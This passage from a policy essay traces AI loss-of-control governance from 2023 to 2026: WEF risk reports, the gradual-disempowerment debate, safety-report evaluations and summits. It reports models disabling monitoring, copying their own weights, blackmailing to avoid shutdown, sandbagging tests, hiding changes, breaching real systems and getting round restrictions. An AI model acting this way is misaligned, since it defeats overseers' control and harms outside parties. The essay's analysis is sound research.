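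The companies' forecasts offer a more modest test. At an earlier meeting, signatories discussed how to predict when models will reach higher tiers (CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*). If a company expects to build a self-replicating model in 2029 but builds one in 2027, the AI Office learns, before any model has escaped, that the company's judgement was poor.

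California and New York rely more heavily on incident reports, which avoid some of these problems because they concern events that have already happened. But both states' laws exclude deception that a developer provokes in a test. Without this exclusion, companies that run thousands of such tests might have to report many of the results, while those that test little would have less to report. California does require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, so officials may still learn about deception in tests from the company's own summary.

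## Gradual loss of control in the Forum's later reports, 2024–2026

The codes and laws of 2023 to 2026 deal with models that evade control, deceive people or copy themselves. They do little to address a gradual loss of control, in which people make fewer decisions each year even though every AI system obeys its owner. In 2018, the World Economic Forum had imagined programs multiplying until nobody could keep track of them. Its 2024 and 2025 reports dealt mainly with the companies that own AI and the people who misuse it, and its 2026 report took up the gradual loss of control.

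### Who is in charge in "AI in charge"

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* was the first edition to list AI separately from technologies such as geo-engineering. Respondents to the Forum's survey ranked "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 29th of 34 risks over the next two years and sixth over the next ten. The Forum thought this difference likely reflected the "possible systemic or even existential nature" of the risks. In their comments, respondents mentioned AGI, but also false information, lost jobs, crime, bias and weapons.

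In its chapter on AI, "AI in charge", the Forum asked whether AI might put "tech – and its concentrated owners – in charge", rather than whether machines would give orders. A few companies and countries control the supply of advanced chips and models, and the Forum expected governments that depend on these companies to let them shape the rules. Even a licensing system could protect the companies that already have licences. In countries with little bargaining power, AI companies might leave hospitals responsible for diagnostic errors.

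The chapter also covers military escalation and countries that cannot afford the technology. An AI system might mistake a fighter jet flying close to a border for an attack, when officers on both sides would recognise the flight as a familiar gesture. The Forum again used "existential" here, to describe the possible results of putting AI in nuclear weapons. One sentence covers loss of control to the AI systems themselves, describing self-improving models to which people give "increasing control over the physical world". The Forum did not explain how the models would improve themselves or why people would give them that control.

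The 2025 edition had no chapter on AI. It discussed AI mostly as a cause of polarisation, through false content, biased algorithms and surveillance. It did have a chapter called "Losing control of biotech?".

| Edition | AI's rank over two years | AI's rank over ten years | Main subjects of the discussion of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29th of 34 | 6th | Market power, inequality, military escalation |
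| 2025 | 31st of 33 | 6th | False content, bias, surveillance |
| 2026 | 30th of 33 | 5th | Jobs, loss of purpose, military escalation |

In the 2026 edition, the Forum stressed that AI rises further between the two-year and ten-year rankings than any other risk, from 30th to fifth. Both ranks come from the same survey, so the difference does not show a rise since the previous year. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) calls technology risks "freshly concerning", but AI's ten-year rank has moved by only one place since 2024.

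### Why a rank is not a probability

For the 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum surveyed its own network again in August and September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and used 1,302 of them. Of those 1,302 respondents, 1,105 rated the severity of at least one risk. They scored risks from 1 to 7 for their likely impact on the world's people, economy or natural resources, and the Forum ranked the risks by average score. The respondents are not a random sample of any population, so the averages cannot show what experts or the public in general believe.

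The scores also do not measure how likely respondents thought a disaster was. Someone who sees a 2% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and otherwise expects little harm, could answer 7 because extinction is the most severe harm possible, or 1 because little harm is the most likely outcome. The 2017 edition had asked about likelihood and damage separately.

Averaging and ranking remove more information. If half the respondents give AI a 7 and half give it a 3, it gets the same average as a risk that everyone rates 5. A risk can also move up the ranking because people have become less worried about another one. If AI stays at 5.0 while inequality falls from 5.1 to 4.9, AI overtakes inequality.

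One question did concern likelihood. Respondents chose the risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. The World Economic Forum reports that 18% chose economic confrontation between states and 14% chose armed conflict. These figures are shares of votes, not probabilities. If every respondent had given one risk a 30% chance of causing a crisis and each of the others a 10% chance, that one risk would have received 100% of the votes.

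The AI entry also covers every negative consequence of advances in AI, intended or not, so the ranks, like the 2016 answers, do not show how many respondents were thinking of loss of control. The text written by the Forum's staff is better evidence of the Forum's view.

### Two paragraphs in "AI at large"

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published on 14 January, has a chapter called "AI at large". Near the end of a section on work and meaning, after a passage on fake videos, the Forum writes: "The ultimate threat to societies is a loss of control to AI systems."

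In the mechanism it describes, agents, robots and automated infrastructure gradually take over functions from people, and incremental improvements could produce a "creeping, structural shift of power from humans to AI" within ten years, without any sudden leap in ability. In the first year at a hypothetical city council, agents draft the budget and officials rewrite a third of it. By the eighth year, agents also handle purchasing, payroll and bus timetables, and officials change almost nothing, because the drafts are good and the council has stopped replacing staff who retire. Councillors still vote, but only on options the agents prepared, and nobody at city hall could draw up an alternative budget.

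The Forum's second worry is the use of AI agents to develop better AI agents. The more companies do this, the greater the risk that they will "cease to understand how those AI systems work". It could also speed up AI progress, leaving governments less time to build the expertise to regulate it. The shift of power may then be less gradual. A council could hire and train people if it had eight years to notice its dependence, but probably not if the same change took 18 months.

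The chapter's three opening findings cover an economy in which productivity and unemployment rise together, the loss of purpose and of agreement on facts, and the escalation of wars. None of them mentions what the Forum considers the ultimate threat, and the recommendations hardly address it. The Forum recommends retraining, income support, public education about AI and minimum standards for large-scale decision-making systems. It also advises governments to track job turnover, trust and political volatility, but these figures would not measure whether the council could still write its own budget.

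An often-quoted line from the same edition, that developments "may lead to situations in which humans lose control", comes from a different chapter, "Quantum leaps", where the Forum describes how AI and quantum computing speed each other up. The rest of the chapter covers broken encryption, concentrated wealth and rivalry between China and the United States, and does not explain how people would lose control. Respondents ranked the risk from quantum and other frontier technologies last of 33 over two years and 25th over ten.

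### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

The Forum claims that small advances could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government, citing *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). In that paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues try to explain how people could lose control without any AI system seizing it.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why institutions serve people at all. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also just by being needed. A government depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company depends on its staff. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

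Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on wages. A general strike costs it about $1.3 billion a week, so it has a strong reason to listen to the strikers. Now suppose AI replaces most workers, so that taxes on wages bring in only $7 billion and taxes on data centres bring in the rest. The same strike then costs the government about $130 million a week. A company that owns a fifth of the data centres can threaten it with a bigger loss by leaving than the whole workforce can by striking. Citizens still have their votes, but the government loses less if it disappoints them.

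Replacing troops with machines would also remove a constraint on rulers, who have always had to consider that troops may refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Culture also changes once AI systems provide most of people's stories, arguments and companionship. Beliefs that ruined their followers used to spread poorly, because those followers could do little to spread them. AI systems could keep spreading such beliefs however much harm the beliefs did. AI systems may also be better than people at following existing bad incentives. For example, if an app earns money for every hour its users spend on it, a more capable designer will keep them there longer.

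Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state could all drift at the same time and make each other worse, even though one institution can often correct another, as when voters make a government restrain a company. Rich companies could pay for laws that favour automation, those laws would make the companies richer, and a culture that admired automation would make both easier to accept. Eventually, people might be unable to get enough resources to feed themselves. This outcome differs from the collapse in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms because the economy could still be growing.

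80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, stresses in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* that gradual loss of control could happen even if developers prevented AI systems from seeking power. If that is right, a model could pass every test for deception and self-replication in the EU code and still contribute to this loss of control.

The closest historical comparison is with rentier states, which get their income from oil or minerals instead of taxing their people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on the use of AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent much of their oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies. Their citizens have been fairly well off but have had little say in government, which supports a narrower version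 of the argument. Norway also grew rich on oil but remained a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. On this evidence, income that does not depend on labour weakens people's bargaining power, but institutions can make up for much of the loss. No past case shows what happens when a government needs almost no human workers, because even oil states need police officers and nurses.

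### Owners, voters and the time to react

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, makes the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, the income goes to their human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax these at more than 50% and give the money to citizens. Davidson accepts that most people might lose influence, but expects power to end up with a small group of owners and officials. He finds it hard to see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would let themselves be pushed aside, especially if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that, if the technical problem of alignment is solved, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

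When the podcast host Rob Wiblin raised the point about ownership with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, Duvenaud called it "a great idea" to try to set up such protections. But they would make people more dependent on the state. A worker who loses her savings today can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has nothing left if a government stops enforcing shareholders' rights. Kulveit has also replied that people may keep formal power but lose real power. The British tax authority acts in the king's name, although the king has little say over what it collects. Kings lost that say partly through civil war and revolution, so the example is weak evidence that power can be lost unnoticed.

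Davidson's criticism seems right about the people at the top, and it changes what governments should prepare for. They would need to spread ownership of AI and limit its owners' power, which is close to what the Forum worried about in 2024. For a citizen without shares, the two outcomes may feel much the same. But a small group of human rulers can be overthrown or persuaded, or may care about other people, whereas nobody can change course in the system Kulveit and colleagues describe.

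*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, proposes a kind of company through which courts could hold AI agents liable. It answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that votes will achieve less even if people keep these powers, so having elections does not resolve the concern.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) offers a more useful test, counting disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Influence here means the practical ability to set important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. People often delegate tasks without losing this ability. A council that lets AI plan its bus timetables has only delegated a task if it could hire planners and take the work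 back within three months. But if training planners would take five years and the buses could not run in the meantime, the council has lost much of its control, whatever its legal powers.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might give them more of what they want. Many patients, for example, would accept a better diagnosis from a machine. The risk is that people would be unable to resume making the decisions themselves if the system turned out to be worse than it seemed. That could begin with a loss of skill, as with the clinicians who became less able to detect tumours after using AI.

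The disagreement about timing matters most for policy. Davidson would leave much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to study it and they will have better AI to help them. *Position* argues instead that governments must introduce taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. This argument is stronger, because although people will understand the problem better in ten years, they will also have less power to act on it if Kulveit and colleagues are right. Waiting is reasonable for measures that a government could introduce quickly at any time, but much less so for those that depend on workers' bargaining power.

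Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) that these scenarios leave out politics. Jedlička argues that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects instead that people would organise, parties would campaign against automation, and countries would adopt AI at different speeds. People might react before the technology arrived, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

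This makes a smooth decline less likely, but people could still lose control. They could lose the conflict, or win it in one country and then fall behind a more automated rival. The outcome would probably depend on when the resistance began, because workers have far more influence while they can still stop an economy than after it no longer needs them.

### AI agents and Davos in January 2026

The Forum's papers on AI agents address the problem on a scale that a single company can manage. "Navigating the AI Frontier", published with the consultancy Capgemini in December 2024, explains how agents work and what can go wrong, including goal misgeneralisation and people relying on them too much. "AI Agents in Action", from November 2025, proposes that companies classify each agent by features such as autonomy, authority and predictability, and supervise it accordingly. An agent that suggests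 delivery routes would need only light checks, while one that can sign contracts worth $50,000 would need close monitoring and strict limits.

This approach works well for an agent that deletes complaints, since the company would ask what the agent may change before switching it on. It works less well for gradual loss of control, because the company assesses each agent separately. It could approve 200 agents, each for good reasons, and end up with no employees who could do their work.

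At the Forum's annual meeting in Davos that January, a session called "The Day After AGI" covered the chapter's concern about AI that builds AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were among the leaders in the AI race, discussed how soon AI systems might develop their successors. Amodei thought models might do most of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Hassabis said a slower pace would be better for the world.

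The historian Yuval Noah Harari told another session that AI is an agent rather than a tool, because it can make decisions by itself. He asked the leaders present whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons, able to own property and run companies. Their answer would affect Davidson's main argument, because income from AI flows to people as long as only people, and the companies they own, can hold property. If governments let AI systems own assets, people could recover a share of the income only through taxation, and only if governments still had a reason to collect it for them.

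## What tests and incidents showed policymakers, 2023–2026

The case for gradual loss of control rests mostly on economics and history. For active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight, governments also had test results and, from the summer of 2026, real incidents. Much of this evidence reached them through the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs.

### What each edition concluded

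Yoshua Bengio's team presented the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the first full edition at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to the UK government. The team published two shorter updates that autumn because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report. The second full edition came out in February 2026, in time for a summit in India.

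| Edition | Abilities of existing systems | Expert views on the likelihood of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Too limited for a significant risk | Implausible, likely, or "low-likelihood" but severe |
| First, January 2025 | Too limited for any meaningful risk, after "modest" advances | Implausible, likely, or "modest-likelihood" but severe |
| First update, October 2025 | Longer tasks; some models recognise tests | No new estimate |
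| Second, February 2026 | "Early signs" of the relevant abilities | Implausible, or likely enough to deserve attention |

Between editions, the description of abilities changed more than the views on likelihood. The 2025 edition replaced "low" with "modest", and the 2026 edition no longer listed people who consider loss of control likely as a separate group. These changes may only be editorial, since no edition counted how many experts held each view. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) reported that researchers had no agreed method for estimating the likelihood, and they still had none in 2026.

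The interim edition relied heavily on mathematical models of idealised agents, which supported Bostrom's argument that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to prevent interference. Most of these models assumed a randomly chosen goal, but as Bengio pointed out, developers do not pick goals at random, and they can influence which goals an AI model learns. The interim edition also compared an uncontrolled system to a computer virus. Computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet, so even a permanent loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic.

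In January 2025, the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described further experiments. In one, people with little time rated summaries written by an AI system, which learned from their ratings. Its summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and some contained invented quotations that the raters believed were real. The report also listed ten abilities that might, in some combination, let a system undermine control. Before releasing its o1 model, OpenAI had tested it for all ten or paid others to do so. The results showed rudimentary versions of several, including a basic ability to reach goals by evading oversight.

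That edition forecast that AI was unlikely to gain the necessary abilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid. In that case, nobody could rule it out.

### The tests behind the conclusions

One measure is how long a task an agent can complete alone. Researchers time skilled people on a set of software and reasoning tasks, give the same tasks to an AI system, and find the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best result had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. The report's second edition put the average doubling time since 2019 at seven months.

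At that rate, two hours in October 2025 would become eight hours by December 2026. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel reported a doubling time of four to seven months, according to Allwork.Space (2026). Doubling every four months would give about 23 hours, or nearly three working days. Agents now often finish day-long software tasks, which fits either estimate. In February, Bengio and colleagues had judged long autonomous operation "not yet feasible" and gave this as a main reason existing systems could not escape control. That reason is now much weaker, at least for software work.

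In a simulated software firm in 2025, the best AI agents completed only 30% of 175 office tasks. Even an agent that succeeded half the time would be a poor employee, but a single success may be enough for it to evade control. An agent with a 50% chance of getting past a safeguard would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Supervisors would probably have several failed attempts to notice, so the danger depends on whether anyone is monitoring the agent.

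Other tests gave models a chance to undermine their supervisors. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, gave several models a goal in a simulated workplace. In some trials it told them to pursue the goal "at all costs" and let them discover that their operators were about to interfere. Some disabled the simulated monitoring and later gave false accounts of their actions. In at least one trial, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to another server. OpenAI reported that o1 disabled the monitoring in about 5% of trials and did the copying in about 2%.

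The British government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested whether models could carry out the separate steps of replication. According to Bengio and colleagues, two models from 2024 and early 2025 did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent on the other steps. Identity checks at cloud companies were one obstacle. A model that tries to copy itself in a simulated office may therefore be unable to do so in the real world.

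The most widely reported test came from Anthropic in 2025. Its model Claude Opus 4 worked at a fictional company, where it read emails suggesting that the company would shut it down and others revealing that an executive was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of cases. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

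### Whether staged tests exaggerate

A test designer can write a scenario to elicit blackmail. In this one, the model finds a secret, a threat to replace it and an email account, and has few other ways to avoid being replaced. The 96% blackmail rate applies only to trials with all these elements. If real companies almost never put a model in such a position, there will be almost no real blackmail of this kind, whatever the rate in tests. A model trained on novels and film scripts may also continue the story as a writer would.

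Anthropic's own results are some evidence against this objection. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 7% of the trials where it wrote that it thought the situation was a test, compared with about 55% of those where it wrote that the situation was real. If the model had only been playing a part, it probably would have blackmailed more often when it thought it was being tested. Still, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determines its behaviour, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

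Staged tests can understate the danger. Bengio and colleagues cite cases where OpenAI's o3 model wrote, during an evaluation, that the task might be a test. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that a high score would restrict their use.

Uuk and colleagues scored published studies on three kinds of validity to assess how good such tests are as evidence. For the blackmail test, construct validity concerns whether blackmail reveals a drive for self-preservation or only skill at writing fiction. Content validity concerns whether one story about one executive covers enough of the behaviour in question, and external validity concerns whether the model would act the same way in a real office. They found "weak plausibility" for loss of control, which they attributed to the immaturity of the tests, and they explicitly rejected the conclusion that the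 risk is low.

Fixes to a model's behaviour are just as hard to judge. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet texts that portray AI as evil and intent on survival, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. That may be right, but the scenario had been famous for months, so newer models may also have learned to recognise it. Anthropic has since published case studies of subtler misconduct, in which agents altered records or hid a change to a program. Governments received a similar assessment in the November 2025 update on safeguards. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) reported real progress in training and monitoring, but often could not say how well the measures prevented harm.

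In February 2026 Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026)). Almost all the evidence still came from laboratories. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, which he chaired, stated that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

### The breaches of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand.

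The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body appointed by the General Assembly, published its first thematic brief, on the breach, in September. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". His 2026 Safety Report lists the same three conditions. Because he leads both the panel and the report, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be.

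The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's two explanations. The ordinary one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, and the more worrying one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better cybersecurity would solve the problem if only the first explanation were true, but if the second is true as well, a more capable agent may study the defences and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

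On 30 July, after reviewing its own records, Anthropic disclosed that its models, too, had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and an unreleased research model attacked other outside systems.

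These models were attempting the exercise they had been given, so much of the fault lay with the people who set it up. To test whether the belief in a simulation fully explained the models' behavior, Anthropic then edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked.

Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow. It said the models never left the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, worked alone and hid nothing. By that account, Anthropic's breaches were less serious than OpenAI's, which involved several cooperating agents and led the UN panel to worry about concealment. However, Anthropic was judging its own product. It also considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but its next disclosure included cases from ordinary use.

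### The October disclosures and a cancelled release

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", which described cases that, unlike earlier ones, went beyond cybersecurity exercises. While working on other tasks, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually it had met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

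In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, so it apparently misled nobody. They objected more to the two months Anthropic took to find and report it, a delay they called "unacceptable", according to Fortune (October 2026).

OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

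This decision resembles the companies' Seoul promise not to deploy models above their own risk thresholds. It also shows that tests can be expensive for the company that runs them, which makes them harder to dismiss as publicity. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged the result. It had also suffered the Hugging Face breach two months earlier, and the public record does not show whether OpenAI would have made the same decision without the breach. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

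### Was the police tip a loss of control?

The answer depends on how loss of control is defined. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no clear, shared definition in writing about AI or in other safety-critical industries. The table applies the definitions in three of the official texts.

| Text | Test | Result for the police tip |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Malfunction: Anthropic could still change the model or switch it off |
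| California's SB 53 | Whether loss of control killed or injured someone, or the model deceived its developer and so made a catastrophe materially more likely | Malfunction: nobody was hurt, and the false statement went to the police |
| Seoul statement | Whether the model has the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | Possible warning sign, if Claude got round a restriction to send the tip |

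The answer is clearest under SB 53. The model may not be covered, because Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models and may fall below the law's computing threshold.

The EU code is harder to apply because of the words "reliably direct". Nobody at Anthropic wanted a false tip in a murder case, and nobody there acted on it for two months. On a broad reading of the code, Anthropic was not reliably directing the model during that time, since an off switch is little use against an action that people have not noticed. The lower threshold that Uuk and colleagues use supports the same conclusion.

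The narrow reading of "loss of control" is still more useful. If one unwanted action were enough, a chatbot that invents a refund policy would also count, and regulators could no longer use the term to identify the dangerous cases. As far as the public record shows, Claude did not resist anyone who tried to correct it. The tip was a malfunction caused by misalignment, and the delay was a failure of human oversight.

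The Seoul ministers' wording comes closest to covering the case because it does not require harm and includes a model's propensities. A model that works around restrictions in small matters may do so in larger ones. But the ministers were describing a source of severe risk, and a spam message to a police website is at most weak evidence of one.

Small changes to the facts would change these results. If Claude had erased the record of its submission, the Seoul wording would clearly have applied. If staff had ordered it to stop and it had kept sending tips, it would also have met the EU definition. SB 53 would still not have required a report unless someone was injured or the conditions on deception were met. If the police had believed the tip and injured an innocent person during an arrest, California might have treated the original action as a critical safety incident, depending on how a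 court interpreted the law's undefined term.

### What moved policymakers

Test results came first and mainly influenced specialists. The drafters of the EU code listed deception, self-replication and the ability to recognise tests in 2025, a year before the Hugging Face breach. *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed in the US Senate that the Department of Energy assess the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. The tests gave the drafters and senators specific behaviours to write into their texts, but the Safety Report's experts still disagreed about how likely a severe loss of control was.

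The incidents reached a wider audience. Hiscott and colleagues report that members of Congress demanded urgent action after the July breach, and the UN panel published its brief as world leaders gathered in New York. The breach had harmed a company outside the laboratory, so officials no longer had to judge whether a fictional office resembled a real one. This answered the oldest objection to the subject, that it was speculative. But the breach ended and OpenAI kept its models, so it did not show that people could lose control permanently.

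Agents' growing ability to act unaided probably mattered most, because the incidents depended on it. In 2023, testers found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at replicating themselves, and most agents that year got stuck in loops. A model with the same faulty goals would then have produced an odd paragraph or a failed program. At a meeting with ministers on 20 February 2026, Bengio said a key emerging risk was agents that run for long periods, hold passwords, use the internet and interact with each other (Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026)). Five months later, agents working together broke into Hugging Face.

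The UN panel had already become more concerned before it studied that breach in detail. In its preliminary report in July, the panel stated that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that evidence of violations was accumulating, according to Rudaw. In May 2024, the interim edition of Bengio's report had called the risk of losing control over existing systems negligible.

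## From the Paris summit to the Bridgetown call, 2025–2026

Bengio's team wrote the first full edition of its safety report for the AI summit France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Safety had been the whole subject of the Bletchley summit, but in Paris it was part of "trust in AI", one of five themes. The others were public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

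The organisers wanted a wider meeting. In French Tech Journal's *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'*, Anne Bouverot, the French envoy in charge of the summit, spoke of doing "everything we can to mitigate the risks" and just as much to steer AI towards good results. About 100 countries took part, and many of them cared more about getting access to AI than about controlling models they did not have. France also had a commercial motive. Around the time the summit opened, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, most of it private.

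The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He argued that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He added that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety but did not mention loss of control. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vance's speech suggests that the American government instead feared international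 agreements would bring too many rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", a phrase trade unions and charities had used about Bletchley for the opposite reason.

### New names for the safety institutes

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute went on testing whether models could copy themselves, and later that year it began funding alignment research, although many people had read the new name as a retreat from the concerns of 2023. The change therefore reduced work on present harms, part of the institute's remit at Bletchley, more than work on loss of control.

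In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses. Demonstrable risks are those that testers can show in a laboratory today, so the instruction leaves room for tests of deception but not for much work on models more capable than today's. Ryan Hagemann had proposed a similar rule to the White House in 2016.

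### New Delhi and the priorities of poorer countries

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in the series held in a developing country. The organisers arranged the programme around skills, access to computing power, energy, science and economic growth, with "safe and trusted AI" as one of seven themes.

They had a case for doing so. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. A health ministry in one of those countries may have a chatbot that makes mistakes in the local language, no data centre and nobody who can test a model. A discussion of how a laboratory in California should contain its next system will not help much with these problems if the minister has only one day at a summit.

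Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention loss of control. Its passage on security and trust recommends industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that leave room for innovation. The leading AI companies separately promised to publish statistics on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. In Seoul, less than two years earlier, companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below a threshold.

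Loss of control still came up in New Delhi, where Bengio warned ministers about agents that hold passwords and run for long periods. But he was speaking at one session of a very large event, and no government had to respond.

### The scientists' dialogues and the call for red lines

Scientists had meanwhile continued the Bletchley discussion on their own. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings that began in England in October 2023, bring together Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist. In Venice in September 2024, the participants warned that loss of human control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all humanity.

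They asked governments to agree on emergency measures, such as registering powerful models and setting tripwires that trigger a response. They wanted developers to be required to make a convincing case that a model is safe before releasing it, if its abilities exceed a threshold. They also asked governments and donors in many countries to pay for research on verification, so that states can check what other states and companies say about their AI.

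Verification is difficult because there is little to see. An arms inspector can count missiles or weigh uranium, but an inspector checking whether a company has trained a model beyond an agreed limit would need to examine computer logs. The company could have edited those logs, and it would not want a foreigner to learn its trade secrets. The scientists asked for research on verification because nobody had a method that both Washington and Beijing would trust.

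In Shanghai in July 2025 the group pointed to new evidence that models sometimes deceive their developers. It asked for "red lines", specific behaviours that governments would forbid. These would take account of both what a model can do and what it tends to do, a distinction ministers had drawn in Seoul. It also proposed that national safety authorities share information and agree on tests through a common body. The Shanghai statement, like the Venice one, is almost entirely about catastrophe and barely addresses harms such as biased hiring software.

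A serious objection to its demand for proof of safety is that it works as a ban on very capable models if nobody can yet show with high confidence that they are safe. Some of the scientists would accept that, but a government that thought it was agreeing to a testing system might not.

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025, with more than 200 prominent supporters. They asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. They warned that meaningful human control would become harder to exert, and listed engineered pandemics alongside disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. The organisers' examples of possible red lines were similarly mixed, and included mass surveillance, social scoring and self-replication. For verification,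 they suggested an impartial technical body comparable to the agency that inspects nuclear sites.

One of the examples would forbid anyone to develop a system that people cannot shut down immediately once they have lost control of it. Nobody can shut down every copy of a model that anyone can download, so a strict reading of the rule would end the open release of any model capable enough to get out of control. That would hurt universities and poorer countries that rely on free models.

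Two days later, Michael Kratsios, who runs science policy at the White House, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on red lines.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

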